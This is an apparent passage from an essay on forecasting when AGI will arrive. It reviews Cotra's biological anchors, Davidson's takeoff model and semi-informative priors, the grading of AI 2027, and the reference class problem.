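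In 2026, Scott Alexander revisited the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He found that the anchors and their weights, which had drawn much of the criticism, hardly mattered. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changed the result.

The growth rate mattered far more. Cotra's report and a later model by Tom Davidson projected that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. Alexander, citing the research group Epoch AI, puts the growth at 10.7-fold. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing power, but she projected that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%.

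A rough calculation shows how much this is worth. Alexander puts the distance from the AI of 2020 to AGI at around 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute. At a constant 3.6-fold growth a year, that takes 22 years, and at 10.7-fold it takes 12. Correcting only the figure for algorithms raises growth to about 8.3-fold and gives 13 years. An error of a whole order of magnitude in the anchors, by contrast, moves the date by less than two years. (Cotra's calculation was more elaborate, so these are not her dates.)

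Parameter error mattered most in this case, but the wrong number came from a doubtful comparison. Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers. They found that the computing power needed to match AlexNet, an early classifier, halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, an efficiency gain of roughly 68% a year. Cotra then lowered this rate, reasoning that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI, which nobody had built. Later research found that algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple gains, and hard ones. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, so Cotra had taken her rate from the wrong class of problems and lowered it when she should have raised it.

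She had also said that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist mentioned that remark in an early critique, though mostly as an aside to an argument about chip prices. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that the model used single values for algorithmic efficiency and chip prices instead of distributions. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Wider ranges for those inputs would have raised that chance without changing the model's structure.

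### How clean the attribution is

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model provides a more direct test because other people have rerun it. Davidson kept the idea of a computing requirement and added AI systems that help with research. The model splits research and development into many tasks and calculates what share of them AI can do at each level of effective compute. It then feeds the extra labour back into improving software and hardware. The AI Futures Project reports that the model predicted AGI in 2040 with Davidson's original inputs. With newer data on computing power and algorithms, it gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

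The attribution to inputs seems incomplete, because a published rerun changed more than the growth rates. In 2025, John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year and cut the amount needed to train AGI from 10³⁶ to about 10³² FLOP (floating-point operations, or single calculations). Crox lowered the requirement because he thought current AI systems could probably automate between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks, which the original requirement did not allow for so early. With both changes, the model predicts full automation of the economy around 2030, with a conservative scenario of 2035.

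Epoch AI can estimate growth in computing power from chips and spending, but the share of research tasks that AI can automate is largely a judgment. At 12-fold annual growth, computing power takes about three and a half years to increase by the four orders of magnitude that Crox removed. By that rough estimate, the measured inputs alone would have moved the model's forecast to the early or middle 2030s. Most of the change still comes from the growth rate.

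A more basic difficulty is that AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can check the corrected models against the event they predict. When Alexander writes that the rerun matches "the current vibes", he is comparing one forecast with others. The attribution shows that Cotra's and Davidson's equations would have produced today's opinion if given better inputs. That opinion could also be wrong, and many of the people who hold it have read these models.

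A reader of Astral Codex Ten raised another possibility, that social pressure had more or less fixed Cotra's conclusion in advance. If she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she might have adjusted another input to keep a reasonable-sounding date. The reader offered no evidence for this and did not accuse her of dishonesty. But an analyst who changes one input and holds the others fixed is assuming that the forecaster would have held them fixed too.

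### Yudkowsky's objection to biological anchors

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the report's structure from the start. He thought the amount of computation in brains or in evolution was of very little use for estimating what an AI system would need. He also expected a new way of building AI that nobody could represent as a steady improvement in old algorithms. He therefore argued for earlier dates, because if current methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find other methods first.

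So far the dates have moved in the direction he expected, but whether they did so for his reasons is disputed. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that no such paradigm has appeared and that deep learning produced results sooner than Cotra expected. He sees one relevant break in the record, around 2024, when developers began to use much more test-time compute, which is computing power used while a model works on an answer instead of during training. He considers this break too small to explain the error.

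A reply, *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors*, argues that test-time compute is the kind of shift Yudkowsky meant. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about a hundred times the training compute of the one before. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4 but still improved, so the relation between training compute and ability, which Cotra's model depended on, had changed. One commenter answered that test-time compute soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't keep growing as training compute did. On that view, test-time compute added about two years of progress but didn't change the long-run relation.

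The reply also criticizes the use of several anchors. Nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor, but have no obvious bearing on how human intelligence evolved. Alexander points out that removing that anchor changes the median very little. But the reply argues that if a method can produce one plainly irrelevant estimate, there is less reason to trust its others. Averaging the estimates doesn't help, because averaging cancels errors only when each estimate is a noisy measurement of the right quantity.

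Attribution shows that faster algorithmic progress is enough to explain Cotra's error without a missing paradigm, but it can't fully settle this argument. A fitted rate can absorb the effect of a cause that the equation leaves out, just as the efficiency of O'Hagan's imaginary machine absorbed the effect of friction. If a new training method makes AI systems much more capable for the same computing power, an analyst may record it as faster algorithmic progress. The corrected model then reproduces the past whether or not its structure is right. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because a steady trend should continue, unlike a one-off shift.

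The AI Futures Project has in effect accepted half of Yudkowsky's objection. Its models still extrapolate effective compute, but they estimate how much is needed from benchmarks rather than biology. But the group thinks comparing computers with brains has a surprisingly good record. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the method around 2000 to predict AGI in the late 2020s. Hans Moravec used it in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, then changed his date to 2040 in 1999, so how good the record looks depends on which of his forecasts is counted.

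### Grading AI 2027 as it unfolds

A forecaster can also write down detailed predictions and score them as the dates pass. AI 2027 suits this well because it described events month by month. Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted specific hypotheses even when a particular one was unlikely. The scenario was not any author's median forecast, so a low score would not by itself mean that the authors' forecasts were too early.

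In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the team gave each quantitative prediction a pace. A pace of 1 means that the real world was moving as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. The results varied a good deal:

| Measure | AI 2027 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
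| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The team estimated that progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, averaging across categories of prediction. Averaging across the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The team prefers the 65% figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers less informative than direct measures of ability.

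In a later comment on Second Thoughts, one of the graders wrote that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and that valuation was now roughly on track. The grader also explained why research uplift, the extent to which AI speeds up AI research, had scored only 17%. The AI 2027 team had originally overestimated uplift in early 2025. METR then found in a randomised trial that open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools. By the end of 2025, the team's estimate of uplift was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. The score is therefore low mostly because the starting estimate was too high, which the method treats as slow growth.

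Time horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on a graph that the authors had shared widely, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their April 2025 model, chosen to reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. In 2025, titotal had complained that the graph did not come from the model. According to the graph's caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%. Lifland compared the graph with real simulation runs and agreed that it didn't represent them, so the 0.66 figure doesn't measure the model's accuracy.

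Even a correct pace score does little to test a model's structure. To turn its score of 65% into a date, the team stretched the scenario's timeline. The 21 months from April 2025 to January 2027 become 32, so the takeoff that AI 2027 placed in 2027 runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. This assumes that the scenario has the right events in the right proportions and is wrong only about their speed, so the score estimates one parameter within the scenario's structure. When the team used its newer model to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff, the same score gave a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

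The score for time horizons also depends on which model is used. The AI Futures Project calculated the 80% time horizon that AI would have to reach by the end of 2026 for AI 2027 to be on schedule. It is about three working weeks under the project's older model and about a year under its newer one.

The structure of a forecast can also include an assumption about how benchmark progress relates to human-level AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks. But a forecaster can expect rapid benchmark progress and still expect human-level AI to come late if she thinks the benchmarks measure the wrong thing. The report identifies this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. Both could have predicted the 2025 benchmark results perfectly and still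 disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive.

### Once AI does much of the research

These tests all rely on years in which people did nearly all AI research. Davidson's extra term for AI assistance moved the median of the biological anchors model from 2053 to 2043. Rerunning the model with data up to 2025 hardly tests that term, because AI assistance had barely begun to have an effect by then.

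Two simple rules show how a large structural difference can stay hidden. Suppose AI makes coding m times faster. If coding is all that limits research, research also becomes m times faster. If half of a project's time goes on experiments that AI can't shorten, the speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/m):

| Coding speed-up | Research limited only by coding | Half the time spent on experiments |
|---|---|---|
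| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.67 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.90 |

At a coding speed-up of 1.1, the two rules give research speeds that differ by 5%. If all progress depended on research speed and horizons doubled every four months, that difference would change the horizon by about 11% after a year. METR's measurements are far too imprecise to detect such a change, so no backcast or hold-out test on years with that speed-up could distinguish the rules. But at a speed-up of 20, one rule makes research more than ten times as fast as the other.

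The two rules begin to give different results at a coding speed-up of 2, Kokotajlo's central estimate for August 2026. Testing them would require a separate measurement of how fast AI software is improving, not just a survey of how much faster programmers think they work. When Anthropic's technical staff reported a median coding speed-up of 2, the AI Futures Project inferred that research as a whole had sped up by much less, because experiments still need computing power. That inference applies the second kind of rule, so it doesn't test it.

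A good measurement at 2 also would not establish what happens at 20, because companies with that much labour might turn to research that needs fewer experiments, and the share of time that experiments take would fall. The AI Futures Project lists this shift among the things its model leaves out.

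## How a reference class becomes a probability of AGI

The models in the last section all start from AI's own record. A forecaster can instead take Kahneman's outside view and ask how often people have reached comparable goals. Nobody has built AGI in seventy years of AI research, so AI's own base rate is zero, which is no use as a forecast.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) is the fullest attempt to get around this. Tom Davidson, who later built the takeoff model discussed above, wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. A prior is the probability someone gives to an event before considering some body of evidence. Davidson asked what a person should have believed in 2021 after going into isolation in 1956 and receiving only a yearly note on how much work had gone into AI and whether AGI had arrived. His definition of AGI also requires that the programs cost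 no more than a human would for the same work. Most of his figures are for the chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if she knows only that it has risen on each of the past N days. Dividing sunrises by days gives 100%, even after only three days. Laplace assumed instead that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of that chance is equally likely. After N sunrises, the probability of another is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the fraction of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the observations.

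To apply the rule to AGI, treat each calendar year as a trial and start counting in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College founded the field. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures. The rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in 2021, then 1/67 in 2022 if 2021 fails, and so on. The chance that all 16 years to the end of 2036 fail is:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. The same rule gives less plausible results for 1956. It would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and 91% within ten years, even though people already knew that ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly.

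The early optimism also inflates the later figure. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived yet, but a sensible forecaster would have had doubts from the start. Davidson compares this to guessing that a building will stand for only another month because it has stood for one month. Anyone making that guess should know that most buildings last much longer.

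The probability of AGI in the early years also depends on the length of a trial. Using two-year trials lowers the chance of AGI in the first decade from 91% to 83%, and using one-month trials raises it to 99%, because the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success whatever its length.

### Starting from lower odds

Davidson's solution is to let the forecaster choose the starting odds. His general rule is:

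chance of success on the next trial = 1 ÷ (1/f + n/v)

Here n is the number of failed trials so far, and f is the first-trial probability, the chance that the first trial succeeds. The number of virtual successes, v, controls how quickly the forecaster lowers her estimate as failures accumulate. Laplace's rule is the special case where f is 1/2 and v is 1.

Suppose f is 1/100 and a hundred years of research fail to produce AGI. The chance for the next year then falls to 1/200 if v is 1, to 1/110 if v is 10, and to 1/1,100 if v is 0.1. Davidson finds the last two unreasonable. A hundred failures in a row are somewhat surprising if each year has a 1% chance of success, so they should lower the estimate noticeably, but not by a factor of eleven. He prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1.

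Doubt about the reference class affects the choice of v. A forecaster could be confident about AGI's difficulty and choose a high v if AGI clearly belonged to one class of equally difficult projects, but she should choose a low v if several classes seem relevant and imply different levels of difficulty. The choice makes little difference within Davidson's range. With f at 1/300, lowering v from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

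With v set to 1, the yearly chances combine into a simple formula:

chance of success within the next m years = m ÷ (1/f + n + m − 1)

For the 16 years after 2020, n is 64 and m is 16. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for the ten years after 2026, assuming that AGI has not arrived by the end of that year, so n is 70 and m is 10:

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, if none by 2020 | AGI by 2036, if none by 2026 |
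|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Every figure falls by three-eighths, because six of the sixteen years have passed. The six extra failures barely change the yearly chance when f is low. With f at 1/300, it falls from 1/364 to 1/370.

Setting the first-trial probability f to 1/300 is equivalent to starting with one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures. The real history of AI adds only 70 failures by the end of 2026, so the forecast depends far more on f than on that history.

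Decades of failure are therefore weaker evidence against AGI than they may seem. Someone who in 2020 put the chance of AGI by 2036 below 1% would need an f below about 1/1,500. With that f, they would have thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take more than 1,500 years, and the failures since then would have changed their view very little. The failures matter more to optimists, since with yearly trials counted from 1956 and v at 1, no value of f, however high, gives more than a 20% chance by 2036.

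### Choosing the first-trial probability

A reference class usually provides a success rate over some period, which the forecaster has to convert into f. If projects in the class have a chance q of succeeding within their first m years, the conversion (again with v at 1) is:

1/f = m/q − m + 1

For example, a 25% chance of success within 100 years gives 400 − 100 + 1 = 301, so f is about 1/300. The conversion also removes the problem with trial length, because a forecaster who switches from years to months gets twelve times as many trials, each with a correspondingly lower chance of success.

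Davidson used four reference classes. He considered the most informative to be ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to develop. He listed 11 past achievements of this kind, from fields such as medicine, transport and energy, with a median completion time of 75 years. Taken at face value, that median gives an f of 1/76 and a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. But the list contains only successes, and the class should also include fields that never reached their goals.

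He tried to correct for this by judgment. His conservative estimate was a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which gives an f of 1/300, and his optimistic estimate was 50% within 50 years, which gives 1/50. He also argued that f should be above 1/3,000, because a serious field that spends a century on a goal experts consider feasible should have at least a 3% chance of reaching it. The correction is large, since with f at 1/76 the chance of success within a century would be 57%, more than twice his conservative estimate.

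Mathematical conjectures provide better data. AI Impacts, a research group, took notable conjectures that had not been selected for difficulty and studied how long they had taken to resolve. An open conjecture had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year. Davidson gave this class the least weight because he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

He also considered technologies that transformed work and society, since many people expect AGI to do the same. He assumed that history contains two such developments. If they were spread evenly over ten thousand years, the rate would be 1/5,000 a year. But Davidson assumed that the chance of a transformative development in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress, which makes it much higher in modern times. This gave him an upper limit of 1/130 a year, nearly forty times the even rate. It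 is an upper limit because AGI is only one of the developments that could transform society. The count of two is doubtful, since perhaps no past technology has had as much impact as AGI would.

The fourth class was a check on the method. Davidson supposed that scientific fields in 2020 were trying to build about ten transformative technologies, including AGI. If his reasoning gave each of them a high chance, it would predict that many would arrive in quick succession, which nobody expects. He put the expected number built in the next ten years below 0.5, which means an average chance below 1/200 a year for each. The first-trial probability can be somewhat higher because the yearly chance falls with each failure, and he set its limit at 1/100. Putting the expected number below 0.25 instead lowered the limit to 1/300. He put very little trust in either limit.

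The table converts each result into a chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020:

| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious research goals | 1/300 to 1/50 | 4.2% to 12% | Most |
| Transformative technologies | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% | Somewhat |
| Technologies in development in 2020 | Below 1/100 or 1/300 | Below 8.9% or 4.2% | Weakly |
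| Mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% | Least |

Davidson didn't use a formula to combine the classes. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 and, when he had to pick one number, chose about 1/300, "perhaps higher". (Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives his first-trial probability as 4%, but that is the chance by 2036 that follows from 1/300.)

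The four classes agree better than one might expect, but this only modestly supports the result. Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak and thought others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He chose these classes because he could get a meaningful number from them, and didn't claim they were the most relevant. His reviewers suggested others, such as ancient ambitions like immortality, or the time from the first idea for a technology to its realisation, as with flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. He didn't work out what these would imply. A class whose members typically took 2,000 years would give an f of about 1/2,000 and a 0.8% chance of AGI by 2036.

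The class definitions also use vague words such as "ambitious" and "serious", which would fit a slightly easier or harder version of AGI equally well. Small changes to the definition of AGI therefore hardly change the probability.

### What counts as a trial

The calculations so far count every year since 1956 equally. This structural assumption resembles the one behind METR's trend line, where progress depends only on the date.

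Counting every year equally causes trouble if the count starts earlier. If it starts in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, nearly seven thousand extra years of failure reduce the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 0.22% (with f at 1/300). But a year in the Bronze Age brought much less technological progress than a year in the twentieth century. When Davidson weighted years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period before 1956 counted for 139 to 220 modern years, and the early start reduced the chance by 2036 only to about 3%.

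Research effort has also changed since 1956. In a second version, Davidson defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total years that researchers have spent on AI. He justified this with the same kind of equation for diminishing returns that the AI Futures Project uses. If each advance makes the next one harder, a 1% increase in total research raises the level of technology by a fixed percentage. Davidson assumed that every such increase has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

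He needed a new first-trial probability for these smaller trials. He chose it so that the forecast would match the calendar-year version if AI research had grown by 4.3% a year, the average for American research as a whole between 1930 and 2014. His preferred estimate for AI was about 11%, based on the number of published papers. At that rate, total research goes through about two and a half times as many 1% increases each year, so each calendar year counts as about 2.5 ordinary ones. The 64 years to 2020 become 159 failures, and the next 16 become 40 further chances:

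40 ÷ (300 + 159 + 40 − 1) ≈ 8%

This is nearly double the 4.2% that the same reference classes give using calendar years. Repeating the calculation for the ten years after 2026 gives about 5% instead of 2.6%, if research has kept growing at 11% and continues to.

A third version defines a trial as a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Davidson based the exchange rate between computing power and research on the AlexNet study that Cotra had also used. Over seven years, better algorithms had saved as much computing power as 5.5 doublings would have added, while total research had roughly doubled. He therefore treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing power. With f at 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 7% if the most expensive training run by then cost $100 million, and 13% if it cost $100 billion.

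Later evidence of faster algorithmic progress moves Cotra's forecast and this one in opposite directions. In Cotra's model, faster progress brings AGI closer. Here it lowers the probability of AGI, because Davidson credits better algorithms to researchers, which raises the exchange rate and makes each doubling of computing power count for less. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as Alexander's figures suggest, the exchange rate would be about 11. Davidson's results for a rate of 10 are 4.4% and 8.1%, well below the original 7% and 13%.

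Davidson also tried versions based on the computation in a human lifetime and in evolution, which gave higher figures. These are his results for each type of trial:

| Trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more total research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 25% |

Part of the increase in the last row comes from versions that count failures only from the time computing power became comparable to the brain's. The central column changes nearly fourfold depending on how a trial is defined. By comparison, varying f across Davidson's full range, from 1/1,000 to 1/100, changes the calendar-year result sixfold.

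His final estimate combined the three definitions and assigned some probability to AGI being impossible. It gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

### Whether a constant chance makes sense

The obvious objection is that the chance of developing AGI isn't the same every year. Researchers build on earlier work, so the first attempts at a difficult technology have almost no chance of success, and the odds improve as the necessary knowledge and tools appear. Epoch AI calls the assumption of a constant chance "somewhat dubious". Davidson's basic rule implies that AGI was more likely to arrive in 1957 than in any later year, because the estimated chance falls with each year of failure.

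One critic, who considered the model worthless, used the electric light bulb as an example. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made one however long they tried. By the early nineteenth century, experimenters could produce electric light, but only expensively and for short periods. By Edison's time the main requirements were in place, and success was almost inevitable. A defender of the model pointed out that Edison found his filament by testing thousands of materials, each with a similar small chance of working. The critic accepted this for Edison's search, but not for the centuries of progress that made it possible.

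Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic but argues that it has little effect on the result. To test this, he supposed that AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty. The chance of completing the full set in a given year then starts very low, rises for some decades and slowly declines, which is much closer to the history of the light bulb. He kept the chance of AGI within the first 100 years at 25%, as in the original model. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. Simulations in which researchers had to complete the steps in order also gave yearly chances within about a factor of two of the original model's after 50 years.

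Davidson also tried keeping the yearly chance fixed, so that failures never lower it. This raised the result from 4.2% to 5.2% with f at 1/300, and from 8.9% to 15% with f at 1/100, less than a factor of two in both cases. He concludes that the result depends mostly on the choice of f and much less on the exact shape of the curve.

This reply works for the person in isolation, who can't tell whether AI in 2020 resembles the light bulb in ancient Greece or in Edison's workshop. Averaging over the possible stages gives her a fairly flat curve, but that result depends on her ignorance. If she learned that three independent achievements were still missing and that researchers had worked on each since 1956, then even with Laplace's generous 20% chance for each, the chance of completing all three by 2036 would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. If she learned instead that only one easy step remained, the chance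 could be far above anything in Davidson's tables. Davidson accepts that his argument fails if there is a reason to single out a particular period as especially likely or unlikely to produce AGI.

### Evidence the method leaves out

Davidson's method uses the amount of research and computing power that goes into AI. He deliberately excluded evidence about what AI systems can do or how they work, trends in their abilities, estimates of how much of the distance to AGI remains, and the opinions of AI researchers. He made a partial exception for the biological versions of the computing-power estimate, and admitted that this departed somewhat from the spirit of the report.

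In 2021 he thought his near-term figures were too high because they left out evidence that the best systems were far from AGI. He suggested that a forecaster who could rule out AGI before the end of 2025 should count the years until then as failures in advance. This lowered his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Those years have now passed without AGI, so his method gives 4.6% from the end of 2025.

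The method gives that figure regardless of what AI systems achieved in the meantime. Davidson's calculation counts the years in which the time horizons METR measured grew from minutes to hours as more failures, which slightly lower the chance of success in the next year.

He intended the result as a starting point for someone who would then consider such evidence. For example, the version that counts research gives a 5% chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026. To raise that to 50%, a forecaster would need evidence 19 times as likely if AGI arrives in that decade as if it doesn't. She might think the growth in time horizons is strong enough evidence, or that it mostly reflects progress on tasks that are easy to check.

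Davidson also says that his framework is of little use when people can measure how far they have come towards a goal and how fast they are moving. His example is the number of transistors on a chip, which anyone could forecast by extending the trend. Forecasters who extrapolate time horizons or effective compute in effect treat AGI as that kind of goal, and if they are right, they have little need for his reference classes.

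## How to judge whether a reference class was chosen well

Davidson chose his four reference classes himself, and some alternatives his reviewers suggested would have made AGI look further off. Anyone who starts from a base rate has to make a similar choice, because every event belongs to many classes with different rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Nobody has a general solution, but a reader can often tell a poor class from a reasonable one.

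### One event, many classes

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, describe a puzzle in which a thousand people attended a rodeo and only ten paid. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred, one of the spectators, is a Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% if we judge him as a spectator, 10% as a former Scout, and 33% as a Canadian.

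The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That rules out the whole crowd, because both smaller groups lie inside it. His advice doesn't settle the choice between Scouts and Canadians, because neither group contains the other, and three Canadians are too few for a reliable statistic anyway. Reichenbach thought that no formula could settle such cases and that the only remedy was to learn more about people who belong to both groups, but here Alfred is the only such person.

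We can work out from the totals that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so someone who paid must belong to both groups, and that can only be Alfred. If eleven people had paid, the puzzle would remain. Forecasters seldom have enough information to deduce the answer like this.

Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the problem arises for all the main interpretations of probability, not just for frequentism, which defines an event's probability as its frequency in some class. Someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief, for example, still has to decide which frequencies her beliefs should match. Some versions of these theories escape the problem, but Hájek thinks they do so only by giving people too little guidance about what to believe.

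Hájek thinks one part of the problem can be dissolved. If every probability is conditional on something, Alfred has one probability given that he is a Scout and another given that he is Canadian, and there is no further fact about which is his real one. But Hájek concedes that another part of the problem remains, because anyone who has to bet on Alfred still needs a single number.

Reichenbach's advice also involves a trade-off. Roth and Tolbert consider estimating the chance that a woman named Alice will die within a year. Nobody else is exactly like Alice, so an actuary's reference class has to include people who differ from her, and each choice about which differences to ignore may give a different death rate.

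An invented example shows what the trade-off costs. Suppose a project's true chance of success is 10%, although the forecaster doesn't know this. She can use a broad class of 400 loosely similar projects, whose underlying success rate is 20%, or a narrow class of very similar projects with the correct underlying rate of 10%. If p is a class's underlying rate, n is the number of cases in it, and the gap is the distance between p and the true chance, then:

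typical error = √(gap² + p(1 − p)/n)

The broad class is typically off by about 10 percentage points, almost entirely because of the gap. A narrow class has the same typical error with nine members, 15 points with four, and only 3 with a hundred. A large class can look more trustworthy than it is, because the forecaster can estimate the sampling error from her data but can't estimate the gap without already knowing the answer.

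Courts face the problem of choosing a reference class in disputes over toxic exposure, property values and drug smuggling, where a lawyer can change a statistic by redrawing the class behind it. In *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, the legal scholar Edward Cheng proposes using the methods statisticians use to choose between models. Under these methods, a finer division of the cases is justified only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the added complexity. This is practical for house prices, because there are thousands of recorded sales. But Davidson's most informative class had 11 members, all of them successes, so no statistical method could have found which features make success more likely.

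### How repeated outcomes settle a disagreement

Roth and Tolbert show that the reference class problem becomes much smaller for people who make many predictions and see the results. Their example is a hospital with two models that predict which patients will be readmitted within 12 weeks. Both models predict the right average readmission rate for every group the hospital has checked, but they disagree about many individual patients.

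To reconcile the models, the hospital collects the patients for whom the two predictions differ by more than, say, 5 percentage points. It divides them by which model gives the higher figure, then counts how many patients in the larger group came back. Suppose this group has 1,000 patients, and the first model gives them an average chance of 30% and the second 15%. The actual rate can't be close to both predictions, so at least one model needs correcting. If 290 patients came back, the second model is wrong about the group, while if 220 did, both models are wrong.

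The hospital shifts that model's predictions for the group to match the actual rate, then looks for the next disagreement. Each correction lowers the model's squared error by at least a minimum amount, and squared error can't fall below zero, so the process has to end. Roth and Tolbert estimate that two fairly accurate models would need about 800 rounds and 34,000 patients to agree to within 5 points on 95% of patients.

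The procedure turns the disagreement itself into a new reference class with its own outcomes. AGI can arrive for the first time at most once, so there is no group of outcomes to count, and Roth and Tolbert say clearly that their result doesn't solve the problem for a single case. Suppose one forecaster's class gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 and another's gives 40%. If AGI arrives by then, the outcome favours the second forecaster by 4 to 1, but if it doesn't, the outcome favours the first by only 1.5 to 1. Either result would be modest evidence and would come too late to be useful.

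Forecasters can use part of the method by finding many questions that will resolve sooner than AGI and for which their reference classes give different forecasts. This helps only if accuracy on those questions predicts accuracy on AGI, which Lifland and Mechanize disagree about.

### Whether forecasters pick the class that suits them

A common complaint about base rates is that each side of an argument can choose the class that gives the answer it wants. Freitas-Groff discusses this as "reference-class tennis" in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, and his own results show how much such choices can change the answer. He looked for classes that might indicate the chance of AGI causing human extinction by 2070, and got answers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined them.

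Comparing AGI with known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and biological weapons, gave at most 0.056%. Comparing it with the arrival of a newly intelligent species, as when humans reached places with large animals, gave up to 67%. Within the second class, the averaging method also made a large difference, with a weighted arithmetic mean of 6.7% and a weighted geometric mean of 0.5%.

Freitas-Groff doesn't find the complaint very damaging. He argues that some classes are more plausible than others and that the spread of rates can still suggest a reasonable range. A collection of classes also shows which comparison someone has to rely on to reach a high or low number. Here, the more weight people give to what humans did to other animals, the more worried they should be about AI. This helps because two people can then argue about one comparison instead of their final numbers. But the top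 of the range is about 1,700 times the bottom, so it doesn't narrow the answer much.

Some years before AI 2027, Kokotajlo urged forecasters to stop using the term "outside view". He had noticed people applying it to trend extrapolation, deference to experts, averages of several methods, corrections for a suspected bias, and even the feeling that an idea sounds too strange to be true. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses involved a reference class. The evidence in favour of the outside view came from studies of reference classes, so people were using it to support methods that it didn't cover. Kokotajlo wanted people to name the method they were using, since anyone who says "reference class" invites others to ask which class and why. He had no objection to reference classes themselves, and gave Davidson's four classes as an example of the proper use.

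Yudkowsky doubted that a change of words would help. He predicted that people would call whatever they were doing reference class forecasting and still pick the class with the answer they wanted. He proposed a stricter rule, that a forecaster is only drawing an analogy when the new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from each other. In the experiments where base rates did well, the new case came from the same set as the old ones, as when someone predicts how late they will be with this year's Christmas presents from how late they were in other years.

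A very mixed class easily satisfies his rule. Davidson's 11 achievements came from fields as different as medicine, transport and energy, so AGI may be no more unlike them than they are unlike each other. But a class that mixed is also a weaker guide to any new case.

One reader replied that even the Christmas example depends on judgment, because the person could count the last ten years, her adult life or her whole life. He thought base rates were no more open to motivated reasoning than other methods. Another reader suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", and worried that people who gave up bad base rates would replace them with something worse.

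A forecaster can also adjust a detailed model until the date looks right, as titotal warned when criticising the number of parameters in the AI 2027 model. A reader can check the cases behind a base rate more easily than a set of interacting equations, but only if the forecaster publishes the list of cases and the rule for choosing them.

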